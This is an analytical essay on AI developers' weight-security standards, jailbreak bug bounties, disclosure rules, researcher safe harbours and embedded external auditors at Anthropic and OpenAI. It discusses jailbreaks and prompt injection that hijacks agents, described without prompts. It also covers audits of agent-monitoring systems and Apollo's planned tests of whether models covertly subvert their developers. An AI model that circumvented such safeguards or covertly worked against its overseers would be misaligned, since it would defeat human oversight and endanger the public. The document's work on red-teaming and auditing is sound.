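### What remains of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's policy used to be more specific. Version 2.2 required the ASL-3 security standard for any model that reached the weapons threshold or could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The standard, which the 2025 activation report reprints, required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It covered attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state hackers who attack many targets. It excluded state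 programmes that single out Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. This standard is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale.

The match is weakest on insiders. In May 2025, when it first applied the standard, Anthropic excluded employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Previously, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the weapons scenario involves many people with an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get it through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable for one scenario, but employees with access are also best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic did add a requirement that a second person approve each request for access.

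The standard's clause on audits required Anthropic to "develop plans". Anthropic expected these plans to include an independent check of its assumptions about attackers, a sampling-based audit of whether the controls worked, and periodic, broad testing by independent red-teamers. In a sampling-based audit, someone might pull forty past requests for access to the weights and check that a second person approved each one. Anthropic wanted red-teamers who were well known in the industry and had done well in hacking competitions. Frameworks rarely specify how skilled the testers should be, which matters because a weak team will find little in almost any system. The findings were to go to management "on an appropriate cadence", but Anthropic did not promise to publish them.

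When it activated the standard, Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% that the standard anticipated. It held a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate, among others. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its controls, but Anthropic didn't say what they were. It also planned to bring in outside auditors and penetration testers more often. Since it disclosed neither the current frequency nor a target, outsiders can't tell whether it has done so.

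Much of this has disappeared from the policy now in force. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but the policy doesn't list those controls or mention penetration tests, SOC 2 or ISO 27001. The wording favours reading this promise as excluding the old audit clause, because Anthropic names red-teaming as a way to assess jailbreaks but names no check on the security controls. On a more generous reading, the promise could carry over the whole standard, audits included. Anthropic will commission an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but that review covers the policy's main procedural commitments, which no longer visibly include penetration testing.

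Anthropic has also changed what it promises about stronger attackers. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least an ASL-4 security standard, which would protect the weights from states. At the corresponding threshold, version 3.4 recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which Anthropic cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. At the lower threshold, for models that help amateurs build known weapons, Anthropic promises stricter security for itself than it recommends to the industry. It advises the industry to guard against "opportunistic" theft, which is close to how it used to describe the weaker ASL-2 standard.

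The details now belong in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The February 2026 report still uses ASL-2 and ASL-3 as labels for levels of protection. It spends about two pages on the security of model weights, including a list of notable controls, and withholds even the title of a neighbouring appendix. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the listed controls, so they are somewhat binding, but a test left off the list is not.

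The August report shows why the scope of a penetration test matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They reached models outside their assigned work, and the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off the company. Nobody took any weights. A red team that tried only to copy the weights could have failed, giving a reassuring result, while this route was open. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures did require penetration testing by partners that deploy its models, but a labelling firm is a different kind of supplier.

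### Five other developers

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security generally aligned with SL2 for a model that could give a low-skilled attacker serious help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could automate that research. For roughly the same weapons threshold, Anthropic aimed about one level higher in its ASL-3 standard.

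xAI also describes an attacker. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it claims security sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That could mean anything from SL2 to SL3, since one skilled hacker and a criminal syndicate are both non-state actors.

Microsoft is the most explicit of the five about testing. For high-risk models, its Frontier Governance Framework (2025) calls for security red-teaming that simulates determined, well-resourced adversaries under established rules of engagement. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) focuses on measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights or safeguards, and relies heavily on the security of the company's cloud business.

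Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) limits access to high-risk models to a small research team and calls for protection against hacking and theft. For models at the critical level, it calls for this protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition weakens the promise for the most dangerous models, because strong protection against states is expensive and slows research. Theft is no longer a concern for the many models whose weights Meta has published.

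### Would more detail help attackers?

Critics object that outsiders cannot verify clauses like these. A promise of "regular" audits is as hard to enforce as the vague promises to pause that Stelling and colleagues criticised. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's critical commentary on the first edition of the new policy, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility lets a company replace an outdated control quickly, but it also lets the company drop a useful test without having to explain which promise it broke.

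The usual objection to publishing an account of a company's defences is that it would also help thieves. Anthropic reserves the right to remove information from its Risk Reports if someone could exploit it to cause harm, though it must disclose that each redaction exists and try to explain it briefly. The objection is plainly right about much of what a penetration test produces. Heron's developer should not publish the address of its forgotten server, and Anthropic would be unwise to announce the exact rate at which data can leave its systems.

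The need for secrecy is a much less convincing defence of the clauses discussed here. A thief would gain almost nothing from learning that a test took place in March, lasted six weeks and involved ten people, or that the company repaired every severe weakness within thirty days and had the repairs retested. A reader could learn a good deal about the quality of the test from those facts. Secrecy has also not always been the reason for short descriptions. In its 2025 report, Anthropic withheld details of its weapons scenarios to avoid encouraging misuse, but it summarised many of its security measures "for reasons of space" and because professionals already knew the approaches.

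Scope is hard to disclose because readers need to know what a test left out, but a statement that the testers skipped the labelling firms would tell a thief where to start. A developer could publish the broad categories that a test covered, such as offices, cloud systems and suppliers, and show the exact exclusions only to someone bound by confidentiality. Dates and repair times need no such arrangement, so the developers could add them to their frameworks now.

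## How can outsiders report flaws?

Most frontier developers run open programmes that pay outsiders for ordinary software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI also pay for some jailbreaks, but only from accepted testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI take reports of jailbreaks but do not pay bounties for them.

### From report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and keeps the flaw private while the company repairs it. For example, the customer of Heron's developer who changed one digit in a web address and saw another firm's contracts would send the developer the address, the steps she took and a description of what she saw. The company then acknowledges receipt, which Anthropic promises to do within three business days in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

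Staff then triage the report by repeating the finder's steps and judging how serious the flaw is. According to Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, whose terms date from November 2026, triage typically takes two weeks. Another team then decides whether the report earns a bounty. If several people report the same flaw, the first gets the bounty. A finder who thinks Microsoft has misjudged a report can ask for one re-review within 30 days. Bug hunters often complain about this stage, mainly about slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback.

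The repair in this case is simple. Engineers add a check that the person asking for a folder is allowed to open it, and anyone can confirm that the contracts have disappeared. Microsoft requires the finder of a flaw to keep quiet until it is fixed, even if the company pays her sooner. She may then describe the flaw in general terms, but must hold back working attack code for another 30 days.

The weak point of these terms is that neither Microsoft nor Anthropic includes a time frame for repairs, although CISA and its partners recommend one. At Microsoft, a finder who imposes her own deadline forfeits the bounty. Anthropic asks finders to disclose nothing until it gives written permission, and promises to repair flaws promptly "to the extent feasible". A finder who has waited a year can therefore keep waiting, or publish and risk losing both the money and the company's promise not to sue.

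### Why jailbreaks fit this process badly

Software usually does the same thing every time, whereas a model's answers vary. Suppose the nerve-agent jailbreak against Heron works one time in ten. If an employee tries it ten times, there is a 35% chance that it never works. She may then close the report as impossible to reproduce, even though an attacker would keep trying.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts a report that hidden text can hijack another user's AI agent only if the hijack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This rule keeps triage manageable, but it excludes a hijack that works 10% of the time, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people would hijack about 100 of their agents.

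A jailbreak also has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or close accounts, but any of these may block the reported prompt and miss a variant, or start blocking chemists' legitimate requests. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if there are "discrete remediation steps", and most jailbreaks would probably not meet that condition. Without a definite repair, there is no clear point at which the person who reported the jailbreak should be free to disclose it.

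Developers also often can't tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. In its software bounty, Anthropic pays once for all the vulnerabilities that stem from one underlying issue. That rule works when engineers can identify the issue, but it is harder to apply to jailbreaks because two prompts that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness in a model.

Finally, the same jailbreak may work on several developers' models, because the developers train them in similar ways. One company's product can also use another company's model. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, and Anthropic asks finders to report separately to each affected organisation. Someone whose technique works on five companies' models therefore has to deal with five sets of rules.

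### What the programmes accept and pay

Google announced a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but SecurityWeek reported that it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and alignment issues. Google still encourages people to report these, but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle problems with content. It pays up to $30,000 for the flaws it accepts, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. In contact details valid until June 2026, xAI asked people to email jailbreaks to its safety team and report software flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.

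In the table, "not established" leaves a question open and does not mean that the answer is no.

| Programme | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs | Entry | Payment | May the finder publish? | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software | Out of scope; reports go to a separate address | Open | Yes; full scale not established | After Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, if Anthropic judges the research to be in good faith |
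| Anthropic, jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | By application | Up to $35,000 | Not without consent, even after repair | Permission to test; anything wider not established |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Jailbreaks out of scope; hijacked agents in scope | Open | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | By application | $50,000; less for partial success | No, under a confidentiality agreement | Not established |
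| Google, AI products | Out of scope; reports welcome | Open | Up to $30,000 | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Out of scope; reports accepted | Open, with some exclusions | $250 to $30,000 | After repair; attack details 30 days later | Yes, if Microsoft judges the research to be in good faith |
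| xAI (to June 2026) | Reports by email, outside the bounty | Open | $250 to $20,000 for software flaws | Not established | Not established |

The companies have a reasonable case for excluding most jailbreaks from an open bounty. People can make a chatbot swear in hundreds of ways, and paying for each would overwhelm the staff who handle reports. OpenAI lists rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine as examples of what it won't reward.

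But the rules also exclude some serious flaws. The jailbreak bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run concern biology, so as now described, neither would cover a jailbreak that produced nerve-agent instructions. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for reports of code injection but at most $8,000 for reports of manipulating a model's inferences. In September 2025, it removed another category, "model manipulation", from its list of awards. Researchers who live on bounties will probably look for software flaws instead.

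OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says little about how outsiders can report flaws. It mentions the company's vulnerability disclosure programmes in half a sentence, and lists support tickets and external reporting forms among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident. Staff then triage and investigate the incident, which OpenAI may be legally required to report. OpenAI doesn't promise the person who sent the report an acknowledgement, an outcome or a date.

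### How the jailbreak bounties work

Anthropic started with an invitation-only programme. It then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks and, according to the company, let participants attack a new safeguard system before its public launch. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later round. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in February 2025, in which Anthropic invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

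Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the current version, which runs all year. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers. They look for a method that extracts detailed answers to many of the questions. Anthropic grades the answers for accuracy and detail and pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion.

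OpenAI has set a more rigid task. Its first such bounty, in July 2025, offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer all ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April 2026, cut the questions to five and required that the prompt not trigger moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, starting with GPT-5.6.

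A fixed task makes it easy to decide who has won, but it is a poor model of real attackers, who can use as many prompts as they like. The Heron jailbreak spread its request over twenty messages. Under the April terms, it would have earned a partial award at best, although it would be as useful to a poisoner as a single-prompt jailbreak.

Permanent programmes improve on occasional rounds because testers can report a flaw when they find it instead of waiting for the next round. Someone Anthropic hasn't accepted into its programme can use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which accepts reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Anthropic's disclosure policy and its software bounty each give a different email address for reporting jailbreaks. An outsider who finds a jailbreak currently has to choose between these three channels, although one of the bounty's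 stated aims is to encourage the use of "one central legitimate channel" for jailbreaks that are already public.

### Lawsuits and lost accounts

A researcher who tests a model without an invitation may breach the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that companies deter safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that only people the companies select have explicit permission to test their models, and that less established researchers also fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies.

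The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises a 2024 proposal by Longpre and his co-authors that companies make two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would shield good-faith research from some liability. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts or otherwise penalising them when enforcing their terms. The second promise matters because a company can easily ban a researcher and quickly end a project without going to court. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid causing harm, but the promises would apply even if their research embarrassed the company.

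In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting protections for third-party AI researchers. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and both type the same prompts. Existing programmes partly address this by having testers identify themselves. Anthropic requires people who test its software to use a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne username in their web requests. Microsoft asks testers to include "MSOBB" in their account names. Anyone can add such a label, so it shouldn't protect an account automatically, but it could reasonably prompt a human to review the account before the company closes it.

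The clearest adoption of the proposal so far has come from a platform. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt for AI research. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company promises three things:

- It will not sue or report people for good-faith research on its own AI systems, even if they bypass its technical protections.
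- It will exempt that research from conflicting terms of service, on a limited basis.
- If someone else sues, it will make known, on request, that the research was in good faith.

Withholding findings until the company pays or copying a system to build a competing product may fall outside the definition of good faith. The statement fills a gap in American law. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

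Companies must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas new HackerOne programmes get the older safe harbour for security research by default, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change what a bounty covers, so a company could protect people who jailbreak its model without paying them. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the new terms.

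Anthropic's safe harbour covers research that follows its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. The company welcomes emailed reports of Claude jailbreaks, but the people who send them are therefore not clearly protected. OpenAI offered broader protection in 2024, when it extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although it paid nothing for most of that research. Microsoft waives any site rules that conflict with its bounty terms and promises not to pursue accidental or good-faith violations. But its bounty excludes harmful outputs, so it is unclear, as at Anthropic, whether people who report jailbreaks are protected.

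Anthropic and Microsoft reserve the right to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against this and recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, then look to accepted practice. The difference matters most when a finding embarrasses the company, because the company then has a reason to decide against the researcher.

### One report for several developers

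Safe harbours don't help someone who finds a technique that works on five companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, a broad disclosure programme at each developer, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone it affects. HackerOne cites the paper as one of the proposals behind its AI safe harbour, but that safe harbour binds only the company that adopts it and doesn't route reports anywhere else.

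Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process, modelled on coordinated disclosure in software, through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and the measures that reduce them.

An intermediary can also take reports on many companies' models. 0DIN (2026), a platform that Mozilla founded in 2024, rewards people who find flaws in generative models. In July 2026 it published a record of a low-severity jailbreak of xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3, and it dates the jailbreak's disclosure to July 2025. Such a delay gives the developer time to respond without letting it postpone publication forever. But any shared channel collects dangerous methods in one place, so its operators would need strong security and a strict rule on which developers receive which information.

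### Should the methods stay secret?

The confidentiality clauses in the jailbreak bounties are very broad. Anthropic's testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, and may not describe the classifiers or name other participants. OpenAI's April terms made every prompt, answer, finding and message confidential.

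Much of this secrecy is justified. Attackers can use a universal jailbreak for biological weapons as soon as someone publishes it, and a fix may block only the published version. The same method might also work on models whose weights anyone can download, which no developer can recall. Delaying publication by 30 days makes sense when customers need time to install an update, but it doesn't help when the update only partly fixes the weakness.

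The argument is much weaker when applied to telling other developers in private. In its software bounty, Anthropic says researchers are free to report similar flaws to other companies and that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". But a tester in its jailbreak bounty who suspects that a method also works on OpenAI's models needs Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI. The stricter rule applies to the flaws that are more likely to affect several developers and could do more harm.

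Anthropic has relaxed a similar rule before. In Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to Mythos, an unreleased model that finds weaknesses in software. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic at first kept the findings within the partner organisations, then let partners share them with others who might be exposed, as well as with regulators and the press. The case for telling others who are exposed also applies to jailbreaks, but the case for telling the press doesn't, because the Glasswing findings were software flaws that their owners could patch.

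The public doesn't need the prompts either. As with penetration tests, summary figures would be informative and fairly safe to publish, such as the number of universal jailbreaks that testers found in a year, how long each one worked and how many the company had failed to fix. A tester who knows these figures can't publish them without permission. Anthropic's terms already let it share or publish whatever testers submit, if doing so furthers its safety research. It could release the figures and warn other developers without changing the terms, but they don't oblige it to do either.

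## Who audits the developers, and what may the auditors see and publish?

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work inside the company, where they can examine models and records that bug hunters never see. Each company picks its assessors, decides what they may look at and can remove confidential material from their reports. Anthropic's framework requires outside review of its risk assessments in only a few circumstances. OpenAI has agreed to separate projects with four organisations.

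### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released by a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because it might sabotage the company's work or because it could automate research. This always includes internal models that do large-scale research without supervision.

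For each threat, Anthropic describes its test results and safeguards, estimates the risk that remains, and explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify that risk. Staff specialists write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway.

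Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full text. Now at least 200 employees do. They can object if they think the redactions in the public version mislead readers, which makes them a modest check on the company.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". The Trust can ask for a review of all or part of any report, but that review may be private.

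To count as highly capable, a model must be able to replace Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times their cost, or AI progress must have dramatically accelerated, meaning that two years' normal progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year at double the rate. AI must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

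A report is significantly redacted if a reasonable safety researcher, reading only the public version, couldn't tell whether she agreed with its conclusions.

Under these rules, Heron's developer would need a review only if its model were highly capable and it withheld important evidence about the model's risks. Heron can help an amateur make a nerve agent, but it is a poor researcher, so it does not count as highly capable. The developer could therefore black out the entire chapter on weapons, including the red-teaming results, without a review. If a successor two years later could replace the whole research staff, the developer would still need no review if it published nearly everything it knew about the risks, because readers could judge the report for themselves.

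The weapons case is a serious gap because the need for secrecy is greatest there, which makes an outside reader with the full text most useful. Anthropic partly fills it by inviting reviewers when it apparently doesn't have to. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has reviewed the chapter on automated research. But Anthropic could stop inviting them without breaking its policy, unless the Trust objected.

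Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable, and outsiders already disagree with it about which thresholds its models have crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic seemed to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Neither opinion makes a review compulsory, because under the policy only Anthropic's own conclusion can do that. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, promised on 5 November to report within weeks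 on where the company stands against its policy.

### What a compulsory review would involve

The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of its reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions were reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but they may criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

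The reviewers start after Anthropic's chief executive has approved the report, so the company may have been acting on the report's conclusions for a month by the time they publish their review. Anthropic says it will work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read all of it. A biologist might accept the security chapter's claim that thieves are unlikely to get Heron's weights, while the security reviewer might not know how dangerous stolen weights would be. Specialists are better at judging individual chapters, but somebody also needs to check whether the chapters support each other.

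### The yearly check on procedure

Anthropic's roughly annual outside review of its compliance covers only procedure, not whether the risk assessment was right. The reviewer might check that the last Risk Report appeared within six months of the one before, that 200 employees received the full text, and that the public version disclosed every redaction. A report that wrongly claimed Heron's classifier screened every conversation could pass if it came out on time and the right people approved it.

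This check is still worth doing because a missed procedure is easy to prove. But Anthropic doesn't apply its rules on choosing external reviewers to whoever performs it, and doesn't promise to publish the findings.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Embedded assessors can look for problems that nobody thought to include in a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. Anthropic gives these assessors access comparable to an employee's.

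In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for assessors. According to CNA, assessors in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact their reports. The third tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second. SecureBio is in the first tier, and METR is so far the only organisation in the third.

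Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on such risks, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed.

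The reports describe different restrictions on customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. CNA reports that these are off limits to METR, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove them from METR's publications. Assessors may still use material they can't quote to reach a conclusion, but if they never see it, they may not know what is missing.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison helps explain the daily access but exaggerates the assessors' independence, because a bank can't choose its inspector or negotiate what she may report, and Anthropic did both. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what assessors published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

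According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donors and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic has a different arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators, and adds that they shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

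### How much can a reader check after redaction?

METR completed another study at Anthropic this autumn, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. McCandlish says the study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. It therefore had older, looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. It is still the clearest example so far of deep access combined with a developer's right to redact.

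METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

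McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is stronger here than for most audits, because the study was about what makes AI research faster. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. A second assessor with the same access could check that interpretation without publishing anything more.

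### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. This summer, it tried deeper access. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and OpenAI's devices never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood Research couldn't independently disclose any redactions.

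On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire, which specialises in analysing what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. The two organisations also plan a second assessment, of monitoring.
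- Transluce will look for weaknesses in the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended.

Apollo has published the most detail. It is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can examine relevant code, datasets and training records, and can question checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

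The rules on conversations are more restrictive. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was down for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it makes testimony less useful when the written record is incomplete, which is when an auditor most needs it.

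The table compares the announced terms. "Not established" leaves a question open.

| Assessor | Access | Staff interviews | Duration | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, third tier | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | Staff encouraged to share information; right to private interviews not established | Not established | None | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
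| SecureBio at Anthropic, first tier | Narrow, for one chapter of a Risk Report | Not established | Not established | Not established | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Pre-approved staff; Apollo may suggest others | Four months | Not established | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Not established | Not established | Not established | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
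| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one large run | Not established | Not established | None | Public after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of trained models' behaviour | Not established | Not established | Not established | Public after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

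Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

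OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. It presents the four projects as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the projects also support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

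The critics are right about the wording, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues about agreed subjects would not have ordinary employee access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion. He also notes that OpenAI mentions the Accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge.

Narrow projects have some advantages. Apollo's four claims are specific enough for it to say at the end which held up, and six people can study them more closely than they could study a whole company. OpenAI also has reason to worry that assessors might carry its secrets to rivals. But an assessor with a narrow brief probably won't find a problem that neither side thought of. If engineers had routed one customer's traffic around Heron's classifier, an assessor reading the company's messages might have come across a complaint about it, but Apollo's team, working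 on subversion during training, would have had no reason to look.

### The three dismissals

In early October, while still finalising these contracts, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.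 In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

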